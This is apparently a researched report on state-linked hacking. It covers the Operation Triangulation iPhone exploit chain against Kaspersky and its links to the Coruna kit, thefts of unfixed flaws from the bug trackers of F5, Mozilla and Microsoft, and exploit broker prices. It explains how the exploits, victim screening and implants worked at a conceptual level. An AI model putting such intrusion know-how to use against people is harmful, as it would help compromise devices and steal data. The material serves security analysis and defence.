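Malware often doesn't help distinguish spies from thieves, because both begin by taking passwords, cookies and files. They differ in what they do next, which the victim may never see. North Korean cases are even harder to classify because the country's state hackers also steal money. In August 2026, Wiz found malicious packages for the programming language Rust, and their servers overlapped with ones used in North Korean operations. CERT-EU listed the case under cybercrime, though it could be both cybercrime and a state operation.

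TechRadar's *Security experts are being targeted with fake malware discoveries* says such attacks are "often conducted by nation-states", but blames cybercriminals for a fake Windows exploit from January 2025. A fake exploit on GitHub is very weak evidence of a state, since it takes almost no effort to post and anyone can download it. The Acrobat campaign is stronger evidence, because few criminals would use a zero-day and months of conversation to target one researcher, although such conversations are becoming easier to sustain. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that attackers can now use a language model to keep up a believable exchange with a victim before sending any malware.

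## Operation Triangulation against Kaspersky staff, 2019–2023

On 1 June 2023, eight years after it disclosed Duqu 2.0, Kaspersky announced that spies had been infecting its employees' iPhones in a campaign it called Operation Triangulation. The attack was zero-click, meaning it required no action from the employees. Each phone received an iMessage that never appeared on the screen, and its attachment took over the phone. Paganini (2023) reports in *Operation Triangulation* that the campaign had begun by 2019 and was still running when Kaspersky announced it.

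Kaspersky (2023) said the attackers had targeted the devices of "dozens" of employees, and it gave no more precise figure when it returned to the subject in 2026. The first infected phones it knew of belonged to people at its Moscow headquarters. Sophos' *Apple patch fixes zero day kernel hole reported by Kaspersky* notes that the original report described an attack on Kaspersky's management.

### From an invisible message to control of the phone

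The attackers used four zero-days, all since listed in the public CVE catalogue. Kaspersky researchers Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023) explained all four at a conference in Hamburg that December and called the attack chain the most sophisticated they had ever seen.

1. CVE-2023-41990, in Apple's font software, let the attackers run their first code on the phone. The flaw was in a font instruction called ADJUST, which only Apple used and Apple had never documented. It had existed since the early 1990s.
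2. CVE-2023-32434, in the kernel, let that code read and change all of the phone's memory. Certain requests for memory made the kernel calculate a number too large for the space set aside for it, and the wrong result gave a program access it should not have had.
3. CVE-2023-38606, in the chip, got past a hardware protection that should have kept the most sensitive parts of the kernel's memory safe even from someone who had exploited the second flaw.
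4. CVE-2023-32435, in Apple's browser Safari, let a web page run the attackers' code later in the attack.

The attackers started with a font, as the Duqu group did in 2011 and North Korean hackers did in 2023. The first code to run prepared for a much larger exploit, about 11,000 lines long and scrambled to make it hard to read. Most of those lines located the right places in memory. The exploit worked on both old and new iPhones, but on newer ones it also had to defeat pointer authentication, which checks that the addresses a program uses have not been altered.

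Exploiting the third flaw gave the attackers control of the phone, and they could have installed their implant immediately. Instead, they removed the traces of the break-in and loaded a web page in an invisible Safari window to examine the phone. If the phone passed this check, the page sent the Safari exploit, followed by a second kernel exploit. This one used the second and third flaws again but otherwise shared little code with the first.

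The detour through the web page kept the implant and the Safari exploit away from anyone who seemed to be studying the attack. The attackers had already used the other three zero-days before the page ran any checks, so to protect those they relied on deleting the message before anyone could save a copy.

### The undocumented hardware registers

On recent iPhones, the hardware protects certain areas of memory even from an attacker who controls the kernel. These areas include the tables that record which memory a program may use. The attackers bypassed this protection by exploiting another feature of the same chip.

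A processor controls other parts of a chip by writing to special addresses called registers. The attackers wrote three things to a group of registers: the data they wanted to plant, its destination in memory, and a short check value calculated from the data. The hardware then wrote the data to that destination, bypassing the protection.

Apple's own software did not use these registers. Larin looked for them in the hardware descriptions that come with iPhone software, in Apple's published source code and in the software for the chip's other components, and found no mention of them. He guessed from what was at neighbouring addresses that the registers belonged to the graphics processor's controller. When he tried to access them, the controller crashed with an error message that contained its name, which confirmed the guess.

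He could not work out how the attackers had known what to write. The check value depended on a table of numbers that he could not find in any other program. In January 2024 the hardware hacker Hector Martin recognised the calculation as an error-correcting code, which lets hardware detect and repair damaged data. This suggested that the registers gave engineers direct access, probably for testing, to the chip's cache, a small store of data in current use.

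Martin's discovery made it a little more plausible that the attackers had found the feature by experiment. They would still have had to learn that it existed, what each register did and in what order to use them. Larin and colleagues thought Apple might once have revealed this information by mistake in a software release. A stolen design document or a leak by an engineer, at Apple or a supplier, would also explain how the attackers knew. Apple fixed the flaw by adding the registers to a list of addresses that the kernel restricts. It obscured the names of these entries, although others on the list have descriptive names.

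### Screening the victims

The web page that Safari opened ran a script to check the browser. Among other tests, the script drew a yellow triangle on a pink background and calculated a number from the picture. Devices draw the same shape slightly differently, so the number helps identify the device. The campaign takes its name from this triangle. The script sent its results to the attackers' server, which then either continued the attack or stopped it.

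A second check ran just before the implant arrived. It collected the phone number, the Apple account and a list of installed apps, and looked for signs that someone had removed Apple's restrictions from the phone, as researchers often do with test devices. It also deleted crash reports and traces of the original message. To recognise those traces, it carried hashes of the addresses of 40 Apple accounts that the attackers used to send their messages. Kaspersky cracked most of the hashes.

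These precautions were good at spotting a laboratory phone but much less useful for spotting a researcher's everyday phone, which looked like anyone else's. The attackers were sending exploits to the staff of a company that studies spyware.

### What the implant could take

Kaspersky named the implant TriangleDB because its developers used database terms throughout, calling a folder a "table" and a file a "record". It ran only in memory and removed itself after 30 days unless the attackers extended that period. It had 24 commands for tasks such as copying files, stopping programs, tracking the phone's location and reading the keychain, where an iPhone stores passwords. The attackers could also send it extra modules.

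One module recorded sound through the microphone, apparently for three hours at a time by default. It worked only if the battery was more than 10% charged, and the attackers could set it to stop when the screen came on. Other modules copied data from WhatsApp, Telegram and text messages. Another collected data the phone had generated about the owner's photographs, such as the likely age and sex of the people in them and any text they contained. If GPS was unavailable, the location module could use information from nearby mobile phone masts.

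Parts of this code could handle versions of iOS, the iPhone's operating system, that were common only before 2015, so its developers had probably been spying on iPhones for years before the attack on Kaspersky. Other parts were for Macs, though by October 2023 Kaspersky had not found an infected Mac.

### How Kaspersky caught the attack

In early 2023, Kaspersky's network monitoring detected odd traffic from several iPhones on the office Wi-Fi. A phone would contact Apple's message servers, download a few kilobytes, then connect to an unfamiliar website for less than a minute and to a second one for longer. The traffic stopped when the phone restarted. The connections were encrypted, so the investigators could see where the data went but not what it contained.

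The investigators made ordinary backups of the phones because the available tools could not copy everything on recent models. They assumed that the attackers could hear them through the phones and read their email, so they met in person, with their phones in flight mode and sometimes in bags that block radio signals.

The backups contained records of how much data each program had used, but no exploit or implant. At the times of the suspicious traffic, these records listed BackupAgent, a program Apple had retired years earlier. Seconds before it appeared, something had changed a folder for message attachments and left it empty. The investigators concluded that an attachment had arrived and then deleted itself. They wrote a tool to search backups for these traces and used it to quickly identify other infected phones.

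According to Kaspersky, the investigators still needed the attachment, so they first logged a spare Mac in to the accounts of several targeted colleagues, hoping it would receive a copy of the message. When the attackers next infected one of those colleagues' phones, the Mac recorded nothing, and the investigators never learned why.

Next they routed the traffic of several previously infected phones through their own server and made the phones trust it, so that it could decrypt the connections to the attackers. Then they waited for the attackers to come back, which happened several times.

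- The first capture was the script that drew the triangle. It encrypted the rest of the conversation with a key that it created on the phone, so the investigators altered the script on its way to the phone to make it use a key they already knew.
- The next infection gave them the Safari exploit, the second kernel exploit and the second checking program. That program's instructions for deleting the original message showed that the attachment was a watch face, a file that changes the display of an Apple Watch.
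- Apple stores an attachment in encrypted form on its servers and sends the key separately in the message. The investigators could copy the encrypted file but could not intercept the key. They changed a few bytes of the file as the phone downloaded it, which made the download fail. The exploit therefore never ran and could not delete anything, and the investigators found the key in a backup of the phone.
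- Similar tampering with the encryption gave them the implant and then its modules.

The investigation took about half a year. It was possible because the implant did not survive a restart, so the attackers had to resend the entire infection chain whenever they wanted to get back in. Duqu 2.0 did not survive a restart either, but its operators could reinfect computers from inside the network. It also helped that the phones used the office Wi-Fi, because an infected phone that used only the mobile network would never have appeared in Kaspersky's records.

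### One of many targets

Kaspersky said it was confident that it was "not the main target of this cyberattack". Its campaign page, *Operation Triangulation*, gave the complexity of the attack as the reason for thinking there were other victims. This is a sensible guess, since a state that has spent years on such a tool is unlikely to use it against only one company, but it is not evidence of any particular victim. Kaspersky also had an interest in not appearing to be the main target.

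Most of the other evidence comes from Russia's FSB, which made its own announcement on the same day, reporting several thousand infected phones. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Russian iPhone users* (2023), the victims included diplomatic personnel in Russia. Russia's national centre for computer incidents said that the technical traces matched Kaspersky's, but the centre is part of the FSB, so this is not independent confirmation. A press account quoted in Schneier on Security's *New iPhone Exploit Uses Four Zero-Days* (2024) put the total at "dozens if not thousands" of iPhones, a range that reflects how little outsiders know.

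The implant, TriangleDB, is better evidence that the campaign was broad. It collected conversations, passwords, photographs and locations, which would be as useful against a diplomat as against a virus researcher, whereas Duqu 2.0's operators had looked for information about Kaspersky's products and investigations. Kaspersky found the campaign on its own Wi-Fi, so most of the victims it saw would have been its own staff. The company was probably one of many targets in Russia, but a deliberate one, because attackers do not infect dozens of people at one company by accident. They may have accepted some risk of exposing their exploits to learn what Kaspersky knew about their other operations.

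### The accusation against the NSA and Apple

The FSB blamed the attack on the NSA and accused Apple of cooperating with it. Apple replied that it had never worked with any government to put a backdoor into its products and never would. CyberScoop's *Possible U.S.-developed exploits linked to first known ‘mass’ iOS attack* (2026) reports that the NSA declined to comment. Kaspersky did not name any government, and in October 2023 it still referred only to "the threat actor".

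The FSB gave no technical evidence for either accusation, and it had strong reasons to discredit American phones and spies during the war in Ukraine. Its accusation against the NSA was still plausible, because few governments could have built this exploit chain and the United States had an obvious interest in diplomats in Moscow and in a Russian company that had exposed NSA operations.

The case against Apple is much weaker. The undocumented registers are the only part of the attack that suggests inside knowledge, and the attackers could have learned about them from one leaked document. An attacker with Apple's help would hardly have needed a font flaw from the early 1990s and two kernel exploits. Apple also patched all four flaws after Kaspersky reported them. However, some suspicion remains because Apple has not publicly explained what the registers were for.

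Kaspersky's reluctance to name a country was partly habit, since it had not named one after Duqu 2.0 either. It also lacked conclusive evidence, because the exploits were new to its researchers and they had no earlier code to compare them with. Agreeing with the FSB would also have made it easier for foreigners to dismiss a Russian company's findings.

### Coruna

The exploits from Operation Triangulation remained in use after they were exposed. On 3 March 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) described a kit of 23 iPhone exploits that formed five complete chains. Two of the exploits used the same kernel and chip flaws as Operation Triangulation. Google learned the developers' name for the kit, Coruna, because one of its later users had carelessly put a test version online with the internal names still in it.

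Google had seen three groups use the kit in 2025. In February it captured part of an exploit chain used by a customer of a surveillance company it did not name. In the summer a suspected Russian espionage group hid the kit on many hacked Ukrainian websites, including those of online shops and local services, and served it only to selected iPhone users in a certain area. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on many fake financial websites and were attacking any vulnerable iPhone that visited, regardless of location.

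The criminals' implant searched notes for phrases such as "bank account" and had modules for 18 apps, most of them cryptocurrency wallets. Its log messages were in Chinese, and Google thought an AI model might have written some of its comments. But the comments in the exploits were in native English, so the criminals had probably attached their own implant to someone else's kit. The phone security firm iVerify, which had been tracking the kit independently, told CyberScoop that the attack had affected at least 42,000 devices.

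Coruna could infect a phone when its owner visited a web page, so it was easier to use on a large scale than Triangulation, which relied on targeted messages. But it was old by the time criminals got it. The newest version of iOS it could attack dated from December 2023, so its victims in late 2025 had gone almost two years without a major update. It also stopped running if the owner had switched on Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that turns off features attackers often exploit. Kaspersky had said in 2023 that the same setting could help against Triangulation.

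### Whether Triangulation and Coruna share an author

The two shared flaws were weak evidence by themselves, because Kaspersky had published the details in 2023 and other researchers had since written their own exploits for them without seeing the originals. Kaspersky at first thought there was too little evidence to link the code.

Kaspersky changed its assessment three weeks later, after its researchers downloaded and decrypted the kit, which some of the websites in Google's report were still serving. Kaspersky's *Coruna* (2026) says that one of the kit's five kernel exploits is an updated version of the one used in Operation Triangulation. The other four share its underlying code, and two of them were written after Kaspersky exposed the campaign.

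The updated exploit needlessly checks for iOS 17.2 and for Apple chips released in the autumn of 2023, although the flaws it uses no longer worked on software that new. According to Kaspersky, the developers built all five exploits from the same source code, so a check added for a newer exploit also ended up in the old one. Someone who had captured and copied the old exploit would have had no reason to add these checks. The code also checks for iOS 16.5 beta 4, the release that blocked the exploit after Kaspersky reported it to Apple, so the developers evidently kept working after their zero-days stopped working.

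On this basis, Kaspersky (2026) said it was confident that the same author had written the kernel exploits in both. In its technical report, the researchers more cautiously "assume" that Coruna is a later version of the Triangulation framework. Kaspersky itself recovered the Triangulation chain, and it has described the similarities without publishing the two programs side by side, so outsiders have to take part of the comparison on trust. Still, the shared private code is strong evidence, and the main alternative is that the original developers sold or lost it and another team continued developing it.

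### The reported American origin

iVerify went further and linked Coruna to the United States. Its co-founder, Rocky Cole, thought the comments in the code read like the inside jokes of American defence programmers. He also said that the kit, which he thought had cost millions of dollars to develop, resembled other tools that people had publicly attributed to the American government.

iVerify was inconsistent about how certain it was that Coruna was American. Its *First known mass iOS attack* (2026) refers to "some evidence" of a leaked American government framework, while its *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026) calls American origin "very likely" in one place and states it as fact in another. Cole himself called it "a good bet, though certainly not a sure bet", according to Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026). iVerify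 sells phone protection, so it stood to benefit from the claim that a powerful American hacking tool had leaked. Its reasoning may also be partly circular. If the tools Cole had in mind include Triangulation, which the FSB publicly attributed to the United States, then Coruna cannot be used to prove that the FSB was right.

Two former employees of the American defence contractor L3Harris told the news site TechCrunch that the company's hacking division, Trenchant, had developed Coruna at least in part. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) quotes this passage from TechCrunch and treats the matter as settled. Both former employees knew about the company's iPhone tools, but they were anonymous, and "at least in part" means other suppliers may have contributed. Google did not name a country of origin.

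How the kit spread is also unclear. Google suggested an active market in "second hand" exploits. iVerify thought someone had leaked or stolen the kit and others had resold it. A week before the reports appeared, an American court had sentenced a former L3Harris executive for selling exploits to a Russian broker, which is one way the kit could have reached the Russian group. That sale does not as easily explain how the surveillance company's customer got it. The company could have bought the kit from a middleman or obtained it separately.

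Galli and colleagues found that the Russian group soon moved from Coruna to DarkSword, another iPhone exploit chain, which worked on much newer versions of iOS. Several unrelated groups were also using DarkSword.

Kaspersky's code comparison and the former employees' account together make an American contractor the most likely source of the Triangulation kernel exploits. This evidence supports the FSB's accusation against the NSA better than anything the FSB has published, but it does not support the accusation against Apple. It also does not establish who sent the messages to Kaspersky's staff, because a contractor can sell the same exploits to more than one agency, and Trenchant also supplies close American allies.

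## Theft of unpublished flaws from F5, Mozilla and Microsoft

The attackers behind Operation Triangulation needed four zero-days to infect Kaspersky's phones, and finding even one can take skilled people months. A state can save some of that work by stealing a software maker's own list of flaws. Large vendors keep this list in a bug tracker, a database where engineers describe each mistake in the software and record their progress in fixing it. An entry for a security flaw may explain where the mistake is and how to trigger it. The thief still has to write an exploit, and it won't work on a computer that has the fix. After such a theft, the vendor needs to know how many of the stolen entries describe unfixed flaws and how fast it can fix them.

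### The break-in at F5

The Seattle company F5 sells BIG-IP, a family of devices and programs that spread internet traffic among an organisation's servers and control who may connect to them. Many government agencies and large companies use BIG-IP. In its *Threat Brief*, Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, counted more than 600,000 hosts behind BIG-IP products exposed to the internet.

On 15 October 2025 F5 announced that hackers working for a state had broken into its systems. According to its *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice that American companies file for investors, F5 had learned of the intrusion on 9 August. On 12 September the Justice Department allowed F5 to delay the announcement, under an exception for substantial risks to national security or public safety.

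The intruders had "long-term, persistent access" to the systems where F5 develops BIG-IP and where its engineers share knowledge. The access lasted more than 12 months, according to the security site BeyondMachines. The intruders took parts of BIG-IP's source code, information about undisclosed flaws that F5 was still working on, and details of how a small percentage of customers had set up their equipment. F5's security chief wrote in *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025) that the customer material was mostly internal notes on matters such as troubleshooting and requests for fixes, and admitted that the company's controls had been "strong in some places and not in others".

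Intruders in a development system can also tamper with the product, as the SVR had done at SolarWinds. F5 found no evidence of tampering, and neither did NCC Group and IOActive, two outside firms that reviewed its code. CyberScoop's *F5 discloses breach tied to nation-state threat actor* reports that the firms also found no critical flaws in the code. Later events made this last finding less reassuring.

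### Sixty-seven days from discovery to fixes

F5 released its fixes on the day of the announcement. BeyondMachines counts 44 flaws, including the stolen ones, while the security firm Eclypsium counts 45. By then, customers had gone 67 days without knowing that a state could read about unfixed flaws in their equipment.

The delay has a reasonable defence. Before the fixes existed, customers could have done little except restrict access to their devices, and other hackers would have learned from an announcement where to look. FireEye had not faced this problem, because its stolen tools contained no zero-days. But F5's intruders presumably knew they had been caught once the company locked them out, which gave them a reason to use the flaws quickly.

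F5 did not disclose in its filing how many unfixed flaws the intruders had read about. The security chief wrote that the October updates covered the "high-severity" ones, so some less severe ones may have remained. He said F5 had seen no exploitation of the flaws and knew of no undisclosed flaw that was critical or let an attacker run code remotely. He based this on "available logs", and some older logs may have been missing after a year-long break-in.

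CISA was more alarmed and issued an emergency directive the same day, calling the intruders an "imminent threat" to federal networks. CERT-Renater, the security team of France's academic network, reprints the directive's orders to civilian agencies in its *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN703* (2025).

- Find every BIG-IP product, and check whether its management interface (the page administrators use to control it) is reachable from the internet.
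- Install the latest updates on the main products by 22 October and on the rest by 31 October.
- Install every later F5 update within a week of its release.
- Disconnect internet-facing devices that F5 no longer supports, or explain to CISA why that is impossible.
- Send CISA a summary by 29 October and a full inventory by 3 December.

Agencies that already kept the management interface on a separate, protected network could update those devices on their normal schedule. The directive did not cover the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies. FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025), from the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, asked cloud providers to deal with their own devices by 22 October.

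### Who broke into F5

Neither F5's filing nor CISA's directive names a country. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Hackers Blamed for Severe Breach at US Cyber Firm F5* (2025) cites people familiar with the matter who blamed Chinese state-backed hackers. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that the breach has been attributed to UNC5221, a China-based espionage group.

F5 had investigators and federal agents working on the breach, so its statement that the intruder was a state deserves some weight. China is the most likely culprit, but the public case against it relies on anonymous sources and their unpublished evidence, and is weaker than the case against Russia over SolarWinds.

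### The flaw that F5 had underrated

One of the flaws F5 fixed in October 2025, CVE-2025-53521, was in Access Policy Manager (APM), the part of BIG-IP that controls how users reach an organisation's applications. F5 at first thought attackers could use it only to crash the device. SecurityWeek's *F5 BIG-IP DoS Flaw Upgraded to Critical RCE* reports that F5 reclassified it as critical in March 2026 because attackers could use it to run code on the device without logging in. F5 also said that attackers had already exploited it. CISA gave federal agencies three days to patch.

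The October fix also blocked the more serious attack, so customers who installed it in time were safe from this flaw. But a busy administrator could reasonably have put off a patch that seemed only to prevent a crash. A thief with the engineers' notes had no reason to accept F5's rating and could have spent months finding out what else the flaw allowed.

It is not known whether the attackers learned of the flaw from the theft, and F5 has not confirmed a connection. The *Intel Brief* from Dataminr, which sells threat warnings, calls a connection highly probable. F5 had rated the flaw as high severity and had said that its October updates covered the high-severity flaws in the stolen information, so that information may well have included this one. But the published fix could also have led attackers to the flaw, as F5 did not warn of exploitation until more than five months later. CybelAngel's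 *PoisonedRefresh is the F5 Rootkit Your File Scanner Won’t Find* says that nobody has publicly identified the attackers.

An attack before 15 October 2025 would be much stronger evidence. In GCVE's catalogue entry for the flaw, *CVE-2025-53521* (2025), F5 thanks two Dutch companies and the Dutch government's cybersecurity centre for help with the investigation. These organisations may know when the attacks began.

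F5 has linked this exploitation to activity involving malware that Sophos and ESET both analysed. *Hackers deploy Linux rootkit on F5 BIG-IP APM devices* (Markovic, 2026) describes Sophos's findings. An installer altered the device's web server program and set the malware to survive BIG-IP upgrades. The malware then hid a web shell, which lets an attacker run commands through a web page, inside ordinary BIG-IP pages, but only in memory. The pages on disk were unchanged, so a scan of them would find nothing. A customer who patched after a break-in could therefore still have had an intruder on the device.

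### The ten unfixed flaws at Mozilla

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, could identify much more precisely what it had lost in an earlier theft. Its bug tracker, Bugzilla, is mostly public, but only certain users can read entries on sensitive security flaws. One of them had apparently used the same password on another website, where a data breach exposed it. Mozilla's *Improving Security for Bugzilla* (2015) dates the first confirmed break-in to September 2014 and mentions signs that the intruder may have had access a year earlier.

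Bugzilla's logs recorded which entries the intruder opened and when. The intruder opened 185 non-public entries, of which 110 were private for reasons unrelated to software security and 22 described minor flaws. The other 53 described severe flaws, but Mozilla had already released fixes for 43 of them by the time the intruder read about them. Mozilla fixed two of the remaining ten within a week of the intruder reading about them and five more within 36 days. The last three took 131, 157 and 335 days.

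Mozilla knows of only one stolen flaw that attackers used. They exploited it to collect private data from visitors to a Russian news site. Mozilla patched the flaw on 6 August 2015, less than 36 days after the intruder read its Bugzilla entry. The intruder must therefore still have been reading Bugzilla in July 2015 or later. If the entry was the source of the attack, as Mozilla believes, somebody turned it into a working exploit within about five weeks.

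Mozilla found no sign that anyone had used the three flaws that stayed open for months, although it could easily have missed careful use against a few people. By 27 August it had fixed every flaw on the list that could still have harmed users, and it announced the theft on 4 September. It made privileged users change their passwords and use two-factor authentication, and it reduced the number of privileged users and what each could do. Nobody has shown that a state was responsible, and the method does not suggest one, because exploiting a reused password takes no special skill.

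### Microsoft's study of its stolen bugs

Microsoft had a similar theft two years before Mozilla's announcement but did not tell the public. It became known in October 2017, when Reuters published accounts from five former employees. *Microsoft responded quietly after detecting secret database hack in 2013* (Menn, 2017) reports that hackers had reached the company's internal bug database, which listed critical, unfixed flaws in Windows and other products and had little protection beyond a password.

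The same hackers broke into Apple, Facebook and Twitter around that time. They exploited a flaw in Java to infect employees' Macs and moved from there into the companies' networks. On 22 February 2013, Microsoft admitted to a break-in, but it mentioned only a small number of infected computers and left out the database.

Microsoft then investigated whether anyone had used the stolen flaws. It compared the dates of attacks on other organisations with the dates when each flaw was added to the database and patched. Attackers had used some of the flaws in the database, but Microsoft concluded that they could have learned of them elsewhere. Microsoft took this as grounds for staying silent, and it had already released many of the patches.

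Three of the five former employees told Reuters that the study had too little data to rule out use of the stolen flaws. It relied on automatic crash reports to show when attacks had started, but a good exploit usually does not crash the program. Organisations with sensitive information are also the least likely to allow such reports, so the study would have been worst at detecting espionage. Two current employees said that Microsoft stood by its conclusion. A spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the investigation had found "no evidence of information being stolen and used in subsequent attacks".

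The former employees thought that Microsoft had probably fixed all the flaws within months. After that, Microsoft could have disclosed the theft, as Mozilla later did with its own, without giving anyone a usable list of flaws. Disclosure would also have given customers who were slow to patch a reason to hurry. Microsoft improved the database's security by separating it from the corporate network and requiring two forms of authentication. Silicon UK called the story embarrassing for the company, which had criticised the NSA for hoarding flaws.

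No one has shown that a state was behind this theft either. Researchers call the group Morpho, Butterfly or Wild Neutron, and Menn reports that experts could not agree on whether any government backed it. SecurityWeek describes it as a financially motivated espionage group whose later targets included law firms, investment companies and Bitcoin businesses. Those targets fit a gang selling business secrets at least as well as they fit a spy agency.

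### How fast a stolen list loses value

Mozilla's figures are the best evidence of how quickly a bug list goes out of date, and so how soon a thief who copies it only once has to use it. Mozilla had already fixed more than four-fifths of the severe flaws when the intruder read about them. Of the other ten, only three could still have been used against a fully updated browser five weeks after the intruder read about them.

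An intruder who keeps access can steal new records of unpublished flaws as engineers add them. The intruders at Mozilla and F5 each had access for about a year or more, so they could have waited for a flaw that suited them. The flaw that attackers used against Firefox users was a recent entry. Removing the intruder is therefore as urgent as writing the fixes, though it does nothing about the entries already stolen.

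Even after a fix comes out, the thief can use the flaw against customers who haven't installed it, a delay known as the patch gap. F5 recorded 24,000 downloads of its new releases in the first week. Almost eleven months later, on 7 September 2026, the Shadowserver Foundation, which scans the internet for insecure systems, still found 795 exposed APM systems without the fix for CVE-2025-53521, according to CybelAngel. Constantin (2026), in *F5 fixes actively exploited zero-day flaw in BIG-IP APM*, reports that Shadowserver counted more than 15,000 exposed APM systems in total that month, so about one in twenty lacked the fix. ThaiCERT's *Over 14,000 F5 BIG-IP APM Systems Exposed Online* (2026) described all the systems counted in April as vulnerable, but the count probably included patched ones.

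A vendor that cannot fix every flaw at once will naturally start with those it considers most dangerous. CVE-2025-53521 shows the weakness of that approach, because F5's engineers had misjudged what an attacker could do with it. The problem grows with the number of unfixed flaws, and AI models that find flaws in bulk can greatly increase that number.

Stolen source code stays useful longer than stolen flaw reports because it can help a thief find flaws that nobody has yet discovered. CISA warned in its directive that the intruders could study F5's code, by reading and running it, to find new zero-days. Patching the known flaws once would not have been enough, which is a good reason for the rule that agencies install every later update within a week.

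In September 2026, F5 released hotfixes for a new flaw in APM that attackers were already using to run code without logging in, according to The Hacker News' *F5 Patches Critical BIG-IP APM Zero-Day Exploited for Unauthenticated RCE* (2026). The flaw affects only systems that issue access tokens to other applications. The vulnerable versions include two that F5 had told customers to install in October 2025, so the flaw was probably in the code while the intruders had access. They may have found it there, but they took only portions of the code, and other people study BIG-IP too. The Hacker News' *F5 Warns 6 Critical BIG-IP Flaws Can Crash Traffic in Specific Setups* (2026) reports that F5 fixed six more critical BIG-IP flaws in November. Nobody has publicly connected any of these seven flaws to the theft.

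## Exploit prices and the sale of Trenchant's exploits

Exploit brokers are companies that buy exploits from researchers and sell them, mostly to governments. Several brokers publish the prices they offer, which reach millions of dollars for a good iPhone exploit chain. Such prices would make people who write these chains, or know of flaws that could be used in them, very attractive targets. However, the published prices are only offers, and actual sales are nearly always secret. The main exception is the case of Peter Williams, a manager at the American contractor Trenchant who sold eight of his employer's exploit components to a Russian broker. Court records show what the broker agreed to pay.

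### Offers for a zero-click iPhone attack

TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* collects several public exploit price lists as they stood in early 2026. The easiest item to compare across them is a zero-click iPhone exploit chain, like the one that infected Kaspersky's staff. The oldest list comes from Zerodium, an American broker that was the first to publish a full price chart. Zerodium seems to have closed in early 2025, when it took down its website and, SecurityWeek found, stopped answering questions.

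Crowdfense, based in the United Arab Emirates, raised its prices sharply in 2024, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*. Operation Zero, a Russian broker founded in 2021, made its best-known offer in 2023, when it offered $20 million for Android and iOS exploits, according to SecurityWeek's *Russian Zero-Day Acquisition Firm Offers $20 Million for Android, iOS Exploits*. In August 2025, TechCrunch reported a similar offer from Advanced Security Solutions, a new company in the Emirates.

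| Buyer | Date of offer | Top offer | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zerodium | 2019, its last known list | $2 million | Zero-click iPhone chain |
| Crowdfense | 2019 | $3 million | Full iPhone or Android chain |
| Crowdfense | 2024, still listed in early 2026 | $7 million | Zero-click iPhone chain |
| Operation Zero | September 2023 | $20 million | Full iPhone or Android chain |
| Advanced Security Solutions | August 2025 | $20 million | Takeover of any smartphone by text message |
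| Apple | October 2025 | $2 million before bonuses | Zero-click chain that reaches the kernel |

Apple is in the table because it competes for the same discoveries. Its bug bounty programme pays researchers to report flaws so that Apple can fix them. Apple doubled its top award for a zero-click chain from $1 million to $2 million, and *Apple's Bug Bounty Program* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the company as saying that bonuses can more than double that amount. The bonuses are for exceptional work, such as getting past Lockdown Mode. A zero-click attack that does not reach the kernel earns at most $350,000.

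SecurityWeek reports that Apple has paid about $35 million in total and that several researchers have received $500,000. Apple does pay large awards, but few people can expect to receive the $2 million maximum.

On paper, a researcher could therefore earn several times what Apple offers by selling to a broker. But the flaw then stays open and somebody uses it to spy on people, which some researchers won't accept at any price. Others live in countries where they could go to prison for selling to a foreign broker.

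### What the lists leave out

Offers vary widely by product. Crowdfense offers up to $100,000 for an exploit that runs code on a Cisco or Fortinet firewall, about a seventieth of its top price for an iPhone exploit. Its list also includes F5's BIG-IP, but with no published price. TrendAI argues that exploits for such devices are badly underpriced given their value to spies, since attackers have used a single one against hundreds of organisations. TrendAI sells protection to companies that own these devices, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but recent attacks on F5's customers support its argument.

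Exploit prices mostly reflect how hard an exploit is to make and how many people can make it. A spy who wants the contents of a ministry's network may get more from a $100,000 firewall exploit than from a $7 million iPhone exploit chain, so an attacker choosing whom to steal from would need to consider more than price.

The best suppliers may not use these lists at all. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) paraphrases Mark Dowd, co-founder of Azimuth, one of the two Australian firms that became Trenchant. Dowd recalled that Azimuth did almost no selling before its acquisition and took on new customers only through introductions from existing ones it trusted. Even governments in the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had to convince the company that they would handle its work carefully. The prices those customers paid are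 secret.

### AI and the market in 2026

AI models now find many flaws, and the added supply should lower exploit prices. Waichulis (2026), in *Security Bite*, noted that many of Apple's July 2026 fixes credited Claude, Codex and other AI tools. Apple also limited how many reports researchers could send to its bounty programme. Mendes (2026), in *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*, links the limit to a surge in poor AI-written reports, so the limit is better evidence of Apple's workload than of the supply of good exploits.

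Broker prices show no clear effect yet. The Crowdfense offers that TrendAI collected in early 2026 were unchanged from 2024. This is weak evidence of a stable market, because brokers rarely update their price lists and these figures predate the summer's wave of flaws found by AI.

More recent information comes from criminal forums, where the Russian security firm BI.ZONE studied advertisements for zero-day exploits between January and October 2026. Antipov's *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* (2026) reports that 32% of the offers were for Microsoft products and 15% for the website software WordPress, mostly its add-ons, and that some deals closed in under six hours. Only a quarter of the sellers said their exploit worked on current versions, and BI.ZONE had no independent confirmation that any of the exploits worked. Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day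 exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026) gives one asking price from May, $80,000 for a flaw in the website program Joomla. Neither source shows prices rising or falling.

Ellis expects AI to lower the price of ordinary flaws by making them easy to find, but also to shorten the life of each exploit by helping vendors find and fix flaws sooner. In 2025 Google's AI system Big Sleep found a flaw in the database program SQLite that attackers were apparently preparing to use, and the fix came out before they could. Buyers who lose exploits faster have to replace them more often, which could raise the price of the few that still work against a well-defended phone.

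Ellis also thinks experts working with AI will keep their lead over AI alone on the hardest targets. His main evidence is a 2025 competition, which is a poor guide to the end of 2026 because models have improved so much since. If the hardest exploits also become easy to produce, states will have less reason to steal them from researchers.

### Why a posted price is not a value

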